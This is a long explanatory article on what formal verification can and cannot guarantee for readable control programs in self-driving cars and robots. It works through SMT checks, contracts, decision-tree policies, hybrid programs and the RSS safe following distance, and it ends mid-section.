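# Formal verification of readable control programs in self-driving vehicles and robots: what it guarantees and what it does not

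## What does it mean to verify a control program that people can read?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking every step, to show that a program or a model satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. In self-driving vehicles and robots, engineers apply it to the software that selects the machine's next action. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, and nobody can follow their reasoning by reading their numerical weights. Some of it is still an ordinary program, such as a list of rules, a decision tree, or a function of a dozen lines. A *readable control program* maps a machine's estimated state to an action and has source code that a person can inspect.

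A control program short enough for an engineer to follow seems well suited to formal proof, because short programs tend to have few cases to check. How much we can conclude about the moving machine from the proof depends on where the program sits within it.

### The control loop

A driving computer works in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

sensors → perception → estimated state → control program → actuators → world → sensors again

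Sensors such as cameras, radar and laser rangefinders produce raw measurements. The perception system, usually a set of neural networks, turns them into an estimated state, which consists of a few objects and numbers such as "car ahead, 42 metres, closing at 3 metres per second". The control program receives only this estimate and returns a command, which actuators carry out by pressing the brake or turning the wheel. The car and its surroundings move, and the sensors measure the new situation. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the program receives next.

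*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional driving stack as separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. A readable program can serve as the planning or the control module. End-to-end systems learn to turn sensor data into a trajectory without separate modules, but readable rules can still check or override the network's output before the vehicle acts on it. A monitor can reject a trajectory that leaves the drivable area or breaks the speed limit, and a simple fallback planner can brake or keep the lane when confidence is low.

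Engineers write many of these programs by hand. Others are produced by distillation, in which a team trains a neural network on the task and then fits a small program to its behaviour. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a distillation algorithm by Zhu and colleagues that alternates fitting with verification. Whenever the verifier finds a counterexample, meaning a concrete case in which the program violates its specification, the algorithm refines the program and tries again. According to the survey, researchers have applied program-like policies only to fairly simple settings, including grid-worlds, two-dimensional car and quadrotor control, and simulated locomotion.

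Language models are the newest source of readable control programs. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) had a 15-billion-parameter code model write on the order of 10,000 candidate controllers in Python per run. They scored each candidate in a simulator and put high-scoring programs back into the prompt with an instruction to improve on them.

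### One braking rule, three claims

Consider a car that follows another car on a motorway under this rule:

```
function control(gap):
    if gap < 30:            # metres
        return BRAKE
    else:
        return HOLD_SPEED
```

One claim about the program is that it returns BRAKE for every gap below 30 metres and HOLD_SPEED for every other gap. Anyone can check most cases by reading the code. One that is easy to miss is "not a number", a special value computers use for a missing or undefined result. Under the usual rules of machine arithmetic, testing whether this value is below 30 gives false, so if a faulty sensor driver delivers it, the car holds its speed while the gap is unknown. A proof covers this case only if it uses the machine's actual numbers instead of treating the gap as an ordinary real number. Whether the behaviour is a bug depends on the specification, the precise statement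 of what the program must or must never do.

A much stronger claim is that the car never hits the car ahead. Proving this requires not only the code but also a motion model, the equations that describe how both cars move, with assumed limits on how hard each can brake. A following car that travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If it starts to brake 30 metres behind a stationary queue, it will hit the queue even if the code runs exactly as written. A safe threshold for the braking distance must therefore increase with speed.

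In temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time, the specification for this claim is □(gap > 0), where the box means "always". This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The requirement that the car eventually arrives, written ◇(arrived), is a progress property, which a car that never leaves its parking space fails.

The claim that passengers care about is that the car is safe on the road. That depends on pedestrians, cyclists, drivers who cut in, and the driver behind, who may not expect a sudden stop each time the gap dips to 29 metres. It also depends on perception, which may report a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 25. Nobody can prove this claim, because "safe on the road" is not a precise property. People can prove precise properties that stand in for parts of it, but somebody has to judge how well those properties capture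 road safety.

### Tests, miles and proofs

A test runs the program, or the whole car, in one situation. Testing is very good at finding failures. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 behavioural competencies they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The trials also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. One failing run is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens, but a passing run shows only that this run passed. *Falsification*, the deliberate search for a counterexample, has the same limit. As Manganaris and colleagues point out, a search that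 finds no counterexample provides no guarantee.

Exhaustive testing is impractical even for the braking rule. A gap stored as a 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly six centuries.

Simulation makes testing cheap, but what a test can show depends on the kind of simulation. In log replay, the program is tested on a recorded drive that does not respond to its actions. If the program brakes in second four, the recording for second five still shows the gap that the human driver left to the car ahead. Log replay therefore cannot establish whether a system recovers from its own deviations, as Guan and colleagues note in their comparison of evaluation methods. Reactive simulators can test for recovery because the program's actions affect what happens next, but the results may not carry over to real roads.

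Real miles answer that objection, at a price. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, worked out how many are necessary. If a vehicle gets through any given mile without failure with probability R, then n failure-free miles support that reliability with confidence

C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the data used for these estimates. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

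Those distances looked out of reach in 2016, but the smaller one no longer does. Waymo lists about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that these are the company's own figures, that they cover only city streets, and that the mileage is still too low to assess fatal crashes separately. Clubic also reports an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American insurers' research body, which found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over 50 million Waymo miles, although in Austin the rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons, over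 7.1 and 56.7 million miles, that also found large reductions.

This is strong evidence of a kind that no proof can supply, because it covers the whole machine and its surroundings, including cameras, brakes, software, weather and other people's driving. But it describes only averages in the places where the cars have driven. It does not identify the situation in which the next failure will occur, and it is weaker for a new city or after a substantial software change, though it is hard to say by how much.

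For the braking rule, a proof tool treats the gap as an unknown and checks whether any value exists for which gap < 30 and the output is not BRAKE. Given the code, these two conditions contradict each other, so no such value exists. This short argument covers all the cases that would take centuries to test.

For a whole machine in motion, Manganaris and colleagues put the goal in a general form: for all initial states in some set *I*, a controller π operating in a given environment produces trajectories τ that satisfy a specification φ. In symbols,

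for every s₀ in *I*: τ(s₀) ⊨ φ.

People choose every item in that formula. For the car, *I* might contain all gaps above 80 metres with speeds up to 30 metres per second, and the environment might include the assumption that the car ahead never slows by more than 8 metres per second each second. "For all inputs" then means all the situations those choices allow, which are infinite in number but don't include every situation on a road. If a lorry hits a bridge pillar, it slows much faster than the assumption allows, so the proof does not apply to the car behind it.

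Few driving systems have even a proof of this limited kind. Guan and colleagues write that most public work on end-to-end driving offers empirical safety improvements rather than formal guarantees, and that formal verification of such large policies is much less developed than benchmarking.

### Readable, explainable, verifiable, verified

Readable, explainable, verifiable and verified mean different things, though writers on these systems often use the words as if each implied the next. A program is *readable* if a person can inspect and follow its source. It is *explainable* if someone can correctly state, in terms a human understands, why it chose a particular action. It is *verifiable* if someone could attempt a proof with existing tools, which requires a precise property and, for claims about motion, a model. It is *verified* if there is a proof that others can check.

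One of Bosio and Mueller's tasks is to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to build up energy over several swings. When the pendulum is within 0.5 radians of upright, the best program they obtained computes a push from the angle and the speed of rotation. Everywhere else, it pushes with full force in the direction the pendulum is already moving. An engineer can read this program in a minute and explain it, since pushing in the direction of motion adds energy.

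The claim that the pendulum reaches the top from every starting state is false. If the pendulum starts at rest, hanging straight down, its speed is zero, so the sign of its speed is also zero and the program applies no force. Under the paper's own equations of motion, the pendulum then hangs there forever. This is a minor flaw in practice, because the slightest disturbance would set the pendulum moving, but a proof of the claim would fail until somebody changed the program or removed that state from *I*. Bosio and Mueller describe the components of their system as "easily verifiable", and that may well be right for a program this short. But the program was selected for its score in simulation, which is a test result rather than a proof.

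Readability does not guarantee an explanation either. Every line of a decision tree with fifty thousand branches may be easy to read, yet no account of the tree's behaviour is short enough for anyone to hold in mind. An explanation may also contain nothing that a prover can use. Some recent driving models produce a rationale in words with each trajectory, and Guan and colleagues warn that these rationales may not faithfully describe the process that generated the trajectory.

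A program can also be verified without being readable. Manganaris and colleagues review a 2019 study in which Sun and colleagues verified properties of a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor controlled by a neural network. The study assumed that the quadrotor's dynamics were linear and that the network was of a particular simple type. Readability may make verification easier, but how much easier is an empirical question.

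When we call a program "verified", we also need to specify what it has been verified to do. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* calls the term overloaded and sorts claims along two scales. The first is the strength of the property, from "no division by 0" to full agreement with a specification of all behaviour. By the weakest standard, the braking rule is already verified because it contains no division. The second scale is the distance between the model and the real world.

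### The trusted base

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything the proof does not check but that must be right for its result to hold for the real machine. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart), set an unusually good example by publishing theirs. Their machine-checked proof extends to the C code and, on some processors, to the binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof leaves unchecked, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

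For a readable control program in a vehicle or robot, the list has these entries:

- The specification. If it requires only that the gap stay above zero, a proof has no bearing on the cyclist in the next lane.
- The motion model. A proof that assumes braking at 6 metres per second every second lapses on ice.
- Perception. The program acts on the reported gap, and the collision depends on the true one.
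- The compiler, which translates the source that people read into the instructions that the processor runs.
- The hardware, from the memory that holds the gap to the hydraulics that press the brake pads.
- The proof tool, which is itself software and could accept a faulty argument.

Some of these entries are more worrying than others. The seL4 developers consider an error in their main proof tool very unlikely, because only a small part of the tool has to be trusted and a separate program can recheck the proof. On some processors, they no longer have to trust the compiler either, because they verify its output automatically. But they concede that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and people have to validate these by means other than proof.

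A kernel interacts with the physical world mainly through its processor, memory and attached devices, whereas a car has to cope with tyres, rain, dirty lenses and other drivers. A proof about a car therefore depends heavily on the motion model and perception, which have no counterpart on the seL4 list. Testing is needed to support that proof, because someone has to measure braking distances on wet asphalt to find out whether the model's value of 6 was justified.

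## How is the program itself proved correct, and does it help that it is readable?

A proof about the code alone takes the estimated state as given and does not model how the machine moves. It can show whether a program ever returns a command outside the permitted range, divides by zero, or commands a constant speed when the specification requires braking. Most methods translate the program into logical formulas and differ mainly in how they handle branches and loops. The pendulum program by Bosio and Mueller is short enough to try several of these methods on.

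### A bound that the pendulum program breaks

In simplified notation, with the inputs renamed, the printed Python program is this:

```
function policy(c, s, w):    # promises an action between -1 and 1
    x = arctan2(-s, c)
    if -0.5 < x < 0.5:
        action = 5*x - 0.9*w
    else:
        action = sign(w)
    return action
```

Here c and s together give the pendulum's direction, x is its angle from upright in radians, and w is its speed of rotation. The function sign returns −1, 0 or 1. The comment specifies that −1 ≤ action ≤ 1 for every input.

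As with the braking rule, a tool treats the inputs as unknowns and looks for values that break the specification. It translates each line into an equation or inequality, adds the opposite of the specification, and gives the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Any solution is a counterexample. For the branch near upright, the constraints are

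−0.5 < x < 0.5
action = 5x − 0.9w
action > 1 or action < −1

and x = 0.4, w = 0 solves them, with an action of 2.0. That is twice the limit. When the pendulum is momentarily at rest, every angle between 0.2 and 0.5 radians (about 11 to 29 degrees) breaks the bound. The other branch is harmless, because no value of sign lies outside the range.

SMT solvers generally have no built-in theory of the arctangent, so the constraints let x be any number between −π and π. A proof that uses this looser description also holds for the real program, but the solver can produce spurious counterexamples that the real program never reaches. Running the program on the suspect input shows whether a counterexample is genuine. With c = 0.921, s = −0.389 and w = 0, the first line gives x = 0.4 and the program returns 2.0, so this counterexample is genuine.

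All of this is calculated from the printed listing, and Bosio and Mueller report no such fault in their runs. They describe the action in their caption as normalised to the range from −1 to 1, but neither the listing nor the equation they derive from it contains that step. They ran the program in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of standard control tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, and do not state which component enforces the limit. MuJoCo can clamp a motor command to a range set in the model file, so the simulator most likely cut 2.0 down to 1.0 before the command reached the pendulum. If so, the experiment is sound, but the limit comes from the simulator, and an engineer who copied the program onto a real motor would have to add it.

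The repair takes one line:

```
    return max(-1.0, min(1.0, action))
```

The solver now checks three cases. If the action exceeds 1, the program returns 1. If it is below −1, the program returns −1. Otherwise the action is already in the range, and the program returns it unchanged. Each case contradicts the requirement that the returned value lie outside the range, so the constraints have no solution and the bound holds. The proof doesn't use the formula 5x − 0.9w or the angle, so the crude treatment of the arctangent doesn't affect it.

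The proof assumes that the inputs are real numbers. Suppose a faulty device driver reports the speed as "not a number" while the pendulum is near upright. The action is then also "not a number", and Python's min(1.0, action) returns 1.0, because the comparison is false and Python keeps the first argument. The repaired program therefore pushes with full force in one direction, which respects the bound but is surely not what anyone intended. If the engineer had used NumPy's clip function instead, the undefined value would have passed through and the bound would have failed. The two repairs look equivalent in the code, and only a proof about actual machine numbers would show the difference.

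### Branches, loops and intervals

*Symbolic execution* runs a program with symbols in place of numbers. At each branch it splits in two and records the condition that leads each way, so every complete path has a list of conditions and a formula for the result. The solver then checks each path separately. The pendulum program has two paths, if we treat sign as a single operation, and both checks are very small. Longer programs are harder because they can have too many paths. Thirty independent if-statements in a row produce 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion.

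*Bounded model checking* puts all the branches into a single formula instead and copies the body of every loop a fixed number of times. The braking rule from the previous section, for instance, needs the gap to the nearest object ahead, which a loop could find:

```
nearest = 200
for i in range(n):
    if gap[i] < nearest:
        nearest = gap[i]
```

If the tool copies the loop body 20 times, its answer covers every list of up to 20 objects. That includes every list the program can receive only if the tool can also show that n never exceeds 20. This is often easy in vehicle software, because programmers reserve a fixed amount of memory for such a list. With a motion model, the tool can likewise copy the controller and the equations of motion once per time step and prove a property of the first ten or hundred steps.

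*Abstract interpretation* trades exactness for speed. It encloses the possible values of a variable in a simpler set, which in the most basic version is an interval. Suppose the pendulum never turns faster than 8 radians per second. Near upright, 5x lies between −2.5 and 2.5 and 0.9w lies between −7.2 and 7.2, so the action lies between −9.7 and 9.7. The analysis therefore cannot confirm the bound for the original program. In the repaired program, the last line shrinks the interval to [−1, 1], which completes the proof without a solver. In a loop, the analysis enlarges the intervals until another pass through the loop no longer changes them, so it needs no limit on the number of passes.

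Interval analysis can raise false alarms. If x lies between 0 and 1, plain interval analysis puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. A sound analysis of this kind never misses a violation, but an alarm may mean only that the intervals were too coarse. The analysis therefore works well as a first pass. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Frama-C, a set of verification tools for the programming language C, uses it this way. One component calculates ranges for the variables, and others use those ranges, for example to rule out run-time errors.

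### Contracts, and two truck projects

*Deductive proof* requires the engineer to write more, but it can handle larger programs and loops of any length. Each function has a contract with a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. In Frama-C, the contract also lists the memory that the function may change (*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, 2024).

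The tool then works backwards through the code from the postcondition. It calculates the *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition that guarantees the postcondition after the code has run. For the statement `timer = timer + 1` and the postcondition timer ≤ 10, the weakest precondition is timer ≤ 9. At a branch, the tool calculates a condition for each side and combines them. When it reaches the top of the function, an SMT solver checks whether the precondition in the contract implies the calculated one.

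This backward calculation can't get past a loop on its own, because the number of passes to undo is unknown. Somebody has to supply a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For the nearest-object loop, a suitable one is "nearest is no larger than any of the first i gaps". It holds before the first pass because i is 0 and there are no gaps to compare. Each pass preserves it because the loop body replaces nearest whenever the new gap is smaller. When the loop ends, i has reached n, so the condition covers the whole list, however long it is. Finding a useful invariant takes some skill. The condition "nearest is at most 200" also holds before and after every pass, but it doesn't help to prove that the program found the nearest object.

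Boulanger and Hernandez, of the French engineering school CentraleSupélec and the carmaker Groupe PSA, write that for many years the industry validated embedded vehicle software only by testing, while aerospace, rail and nuclear companies took up formal verification. The truck maker Scania is an exception with published figures. In *Deductive Functional Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded C-Code*, Gurov, Lidström and colleagues (2017) verified part of a Scania module that takes over power steering when the primary steering circuit fails. The module, which Scania's engineers had written by hand, had 1,400 lines of C in ten functions and no loops, so the team needed no loop invariants.

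The requirements document contained 27 requirements, of which the team set 14 aside. Six belonged to other modules, five depended on the output of other modules, and three concerned behaviour over time, which their tool could not express. They had time to verify 10 of the remaining 13. The proof ran in 165 seconds, but preparing it took one to one and a half person-months and about 700 lines of annotations, one for every two lines of code.

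They found no functional errors in the code, but they found two requirements that contradicted each other on a straightforward reading. The author had meant engineers to apply them in a certain order but had not written that down. No program can satisfy both requirements as written, so a proof cannot succeed until the conflict is resolved. The benefit of proving the code itself is harder to judge. The proof showed that a module already in use met ten requirements, but because it revealed no bugs, it is unclear whether it would have caught more than Scania's tests.

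Later work at Scania by Amilon and colleagues covered two smaller modules. One, with 88 lines of C, warns the driver when the steering fluid runs low. The other, with 38 lines, blocks the gearbox valves of an electric vehicle when the motor might overspeed. Frama-C split the two proofs into 80 and 86 separate conditions and proved them all, in 8.4 and 14.8 seconds. Each module took about two weeks of human work, and its specification was roughly three times as long as its code. The verified code still failed a check against MISRA-C, the coding guidelines that carmakers use to avoid error-prone constructs, with six reported violations in each module. A contract about outputs also doesn't stop a function from calling parts of the truck's software that it shouldn't, so the team built a separate checker for that.

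### Programs that nobody wrote

The Scania engineers knew what each line of their module was for. A proof is more attractive for a program distilled from a neural network, because no engineer wrote its lines with a purpose in mind. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a trained network. VIPER records the network's choices in many states and gives extra weight to states where a wrong choice would do more harm. It also runs each new tree and records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.

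Their strongest proof concerns a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces around a frictionless box and a paddle must meet it at the bottom. The tree controlling the paddle had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, the team wrote the ball's movement and the tree's decisions as linear constraints, with one copy for each time step. They only had to check a limited number of steps, because a ball that starts in the upper half of the box with a vertical speed of at least 1 returns there within 40 steps, and a paddle that cannot miss during one such round trip can never miss.

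The SMT solver Z3 found that the controller can lose when the ball starts close to the screen's edge, because the paddle may jitter back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand, saw that the tree chose badly in one region, and corrected it by adding a node at the top. They also found that a slightly longer paddle would remove the problem, which means changing the machine instead of the program. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

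The team proved much less about the other two tasks. In cart-pole, a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, and a tree with only three nodes achieved a perfect score. The safety proof covers only the first ten time steps, assumes that all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero, and uses a linear approximation of the motion. For a version in which the cart only has to balance the pole, they tried to prove that the system settles with the pole upright. Neither the tree nor the original network had this property, despite their perfect scores. To get a proof for a small region around upright, they had to fit a new tree to a different controller.

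The researchers had no equations of motion for the real Atari game of Pong, so they could not prove anything about winning or losing. They took five random states and calculated how far the inputs could shift before a decision tree with 769 nodes changed its action. The limits ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 in the game's units. This proves that the tree's action stays the same for smaller shifts around those five states, but not that the action is a good one.

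*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applies a method called PIRL to a task closer to driving, controlling a car in the racing simulator TORCS. PIRL takes a template from an engineer and searches within it for a short program that imitates a trained network. The published acceleration program has a single branch, which sets the target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.44 near the centre of the track and 0.40 elsewhere. The command is the sum of 3.97 times the current error, 0.01 times the sum of the last five errors, and 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed.

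This program has been proved smooth, meaning that if the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The printed coefficients show where such a figure comes from. A change of 0.006 in engine speed moves the command by at most (3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) × 0.006, about 0.32. If the program also switches branches at that moment, the target shifts by 0.04, which adds (3.97 + 5 × 0.01) × 0.04, about 0.16. The total is 0.48, just under the proved limit, and a third of it comes from the if-statement.

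Verma and colleagues also proved that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03. Interval arithmetic on the printed program gives a slightly tighter range, about −51.2 to 50.6. They call these bounds "not very useful" in TORCS because the simulator clips the commands anyway, as MuJoCo probably did for the pendulum. A follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), contains another smoothness proof of the same form. None of these properties guarantees that a car stays on the track. The evidence for that comes from test drives. The readable programs were slower than the networks (2 minutes 39 seconds against 1 minute 50 on the harder training track), but they finished races on four unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed.

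### Easy to read, easy to prove?

Both projects present their programs as easier to verify than neural networks, and Bastani and colleagues' timings seem to support this. Each of the five robustness checks on their Atari tree took less than three seconds. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, was run on a network for the same game at the same five states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and ran for an hour on the fifth without an answer. Verma and colleagues did not try a network verifier because they judged their network, with three layers of 600 units, too large for the tools of 2018.

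But the same paper on VIPER compares two trees that played equally well, one with 769 nodes and one, produced by an older algorithm, with 7,967. Checking one state took 36 to 40 seconds with the larger tree. Its individual lines are as readable as the smaller tree's, so the slowdown comes from its size. Few people would call even 769 nodes readable as a whole. The solver benefits from the structure of a tree, because each path from the top to a decision is a list of comparisons between one variable and one number, and such constraints are about the easiest to solve.

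Some very readable code is hard to verify. The textbook formula for stopping distance, `v*v/(2*b)`, multiplies and divides unknowns, so it may take a solver longer to check than a thousand linear comparisons. For linear constraints over the real numbers, a solver can always reach an answer, usually quickly. General methods also exist for products of unknowns, but they can take impractically long. No method works in every case for code that also uses sines and arctangents.

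Calls to library functions are another obstacle that a reader hardly notices. An engineer knows what arctan2 does from its name, but its code lies outside the program, so somebody has to write a contract for it, and the proof assumes that the contract holds. For the 88-line steering fluid module, Amilon and colleagues wrote 109 lines of contracts for functions in other modules. Gurov and colleagues list further features of C code that hindered their proofs, including implicit conversions between types, two names for the same piece of memory, and true-or-false variables that C stores as integers and that can therefore hold values such as 7.

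Floating-point arithmetic is worse, because lines of code that look correct can be wrong. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not the next one, so adding 1 to that value leaves it unchanged. Scania's scheduler calls its modules every 10 milliseconds. If a timer of this type counted up at each call, it would stop after about 47 hours, but a proof that treats the timer as a real number would show that it counts forever. Solvers can model machine numbers bit by bit, but a single multiplication then becomes thousands of logical constraints. The toy Pong proof avoids this by treating positions and speeds as real numbers, so it leaves rounding errors in the trusted base.

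Code that few people could follow can still pass verification. Engineers have checked the code of four adaptive cruise controllers, which hold a set distance to the car ahead, against the same motion model and safety requirement. The shortest, essentially one line that multiplied a speed difference by three, failed. A predictive controller passed, although it had more than 5,500 lines, including 348 separate feedback formulas that a software package had exported to C.

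The neural controller in that group had a single hidden layer of 30 units. The bounded model checker CBMC timed out after an hour on this network, while Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, took about a minute to find a state in which the network brakes too weakly. The choice of tool mattered more than legibility here, probably because Marabou's design suits the structure of such networks. Each unit switches between active and inactive at a plane in the network's three-dimensional input space, and 30 planes divide that space into at most 4,526 regions, far fewer than the 2³⁰ combinations that 30 independent units would allow. The hidden layer computes a linear formula in each region, so a small network resembles a large decision tree with formulas at its leaves.

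If the model of the world is finite, the form of the controller matters even less. According to Manganaris and colleagues, a model checker explores all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirms the specification or returns a run that violates it. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, applied this to small networks whose weights a language model had written as plain numbers. His tool runs the network in every state it can reach to get an action, then computes the probability that the requirement holds. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states. He also shows how to build the rule "if f₁ ≥ 3 and f₂ ≥ 2, select action a" from five artificial neurons. The rule and the neurons choose the same actions, so the model checker returns the same result for both, though only the rule is readable. This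 works for small worlds such as grids and simple transport tasks, but a car's speed and distance vary continuously, and dividing them finely enough to be useful makes the number of states explode.

Readability seems to help the people doing the verification more than it helps the solver. At Scania the solver ran for minutes, but the engineers worked for weeks, mostly working out what each function does and writing that down as contracts. It is hard to see how they could have done this for code nobody could follow. Readability also helps after a failed proof, when someone has to decide whether the program, the specification or an assumption is wrong. Bastani and colleagues could repair their Pong tree because they could see which decision was wrong, but they had to rerun the proof to know that the repair was enough.

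A network can be repaired too, although it has no single node for an engineer to correct. Gross had the language model edit the weights. In one run, the edits raised the network's agreement with the best actions to 98.4% but made it violate its safety requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and after one more round of edits the network met the requirement again.

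## How is a proof extended from the code to the moving machine?

With the first section's braking rule, a car can hit a stationary queue even though the code runs without error. A proof about the code covers only what happens each time the program runs. Between runs, the car keeps moving on its last command. If the program runs every half second, a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres from one run to the next. A proof about the car has to include that motion, so it needs a single mathematical model of both the program's decisions and the physics.

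### Programs that contain differential equations

A *hybrid program* is an object of this kind. It mixes ordinary assignments and tests with differential equations, which state how fast each quantity changes. The following one describes a car that follows another:

```
(
  (  ?(gap ≥ d);  a := *;  ?(−8 ≤ a ≤ 2)     # far enough: drive freely
   ∪ a := *;  ?(a ≤ −6)                       # brake
   ∪ ?(v = 0);  a := 0 );                     # stopped: stay stopped
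  t := 0;
  { x' = v,  v' = a,  t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0.5 }
)*
```

Here x is the follower's position, v its speed and a its acceleration. The assignment `a := *` sets a to any value, and a test such as `?(a ≤ −6)` discards every run in which the condition is false. The symbol ∪ lets the car take any of the three options. The line in braces then moves the car for at most half a second according to the equations, and the star repeats the whole cycle any number of times. Similar lines, omitted here, let the leader brake at up to 8 m/s².

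The program allows any acceleration within these limits, so a proof about it covers every controller that stays within them, whether smooth or jerky. Engineers call such a set of permitted choices a control envelope.

The proof would mean little without the third option. The model requires v ≥ 0 because brakes do not push a car backwards. If a stopped car could only brake, its speed would have to drop below zero at once, which the model forbids, so no time could pass. The run could not continue to a crash, and the proof would succeed for the wrong reason. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) includes this option in its car model so that time can pass while a car stands still.

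*Differential dynamic logic* is a language for stating and proving claims about hybrid programs. The formula [α]P means that P holds in every state that any run of the program α can reach, and ⟨α⟩P means that at least one run reaches a state where P holds. A typical safety claim has the form

start → [α](gap > 0),

which means that no run from a permitted starting state ever closes the gap. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover developed at Carnegie Mellon University, checks proofs in this logic.

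Because the cycle can repeat any number of times, the proof needs an invariant that rules out a collision, just as a proof about a loop in ordinary code needs an invariant. The prover must show that each pass through the cycle preserves the invariant, including while the vehicle or robot moves according to its differential equations. It can solve these equations when the solution is simple, as it is for constant acceleration. It can also leave them unsolved and calculate how fast the quantities in the invariant change, which is enough if they only ever change in the safe direction. Both methods leave a problem in real arithmetic. The time needed to solve it can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so people usually have to break it into smaller steps.

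### The safe following distance, term by term

The hybrid program above does not specify the distance d. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a formula for it. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The formula is part of their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. The rules do not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car hemmed in on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that steers into it.

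Suppose the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case the follower is accelerating at that moment and continues to do so for its whole response time before it starts to brake. To avoid a collision, it has to stop behind the point where the leader stops. A car that slows from speed v at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2b). This gives

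d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the response time, A is the follower's greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it can count on, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the leader. With both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
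|---|---|---|
| vρ | distance the follower covers during its response time at its present speed | 15.00 m |
| ½Aρ² | extra distance because it accelerates during that time | 0.25 m |
| (v + Aρ)²/(2b) | its braking distance from the new speed of 31 m/s | 80.08 m |
| −u²/(2B) | the leader's braking distance, which the follower can use as well | −56.25 m |
| d | safe distance | 39.08 m |

About half of the 39.1 metres comes from the difference between the two cars' brakes. If the follower were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², 19.1 metres would be enough. If nothing were assumed about the leader's brakes, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and stay 95.3 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the parameters, whose correct values are still disputed. They also state that the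 proof no longer holds if the leader brakes harder than B.

### Why the rule yields an invariant

The rule preserves the order of the two *stopping points*, the places where the cars would come to rest if the follower braked at b and the leader at B from now on. These are x + v²/(2b) for the follower and y + u²/(2B) for the leader, where y is the leader's position. The invariant requires the follower to be behind the leader and the follower's stopping point to be behind the leader's. The distance d is not itself an invariant, because the gap may well fall below d when the leader brakes, and the follower then has to respond.

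While the follower accelerates at a, its stopping point moves at speed v(1 + a/b). If the follower brakes at b, its stopping point stays still, and if it brakes harder, the stopping point moves back towards the car. Likewise, the leader's stopping point stays still when the leader brakes at B and moves forward when it brakes less. So while the follower brakes at b or harder, its stopping point cannot overtake the leader's.

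The danger comes from the half second in which the follower may still accelerate. At a gap of 39.08 metres, the stopping points are 39.08 + 56.25 − 75 = 20.33 metres apart. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second moves the follower's stopping point from 75 to 95.33 metres from its starting position, which uses up that margin exactly. At any larger gap, some margin remains. If the gap is smaller when the program next runs, the program must brake.

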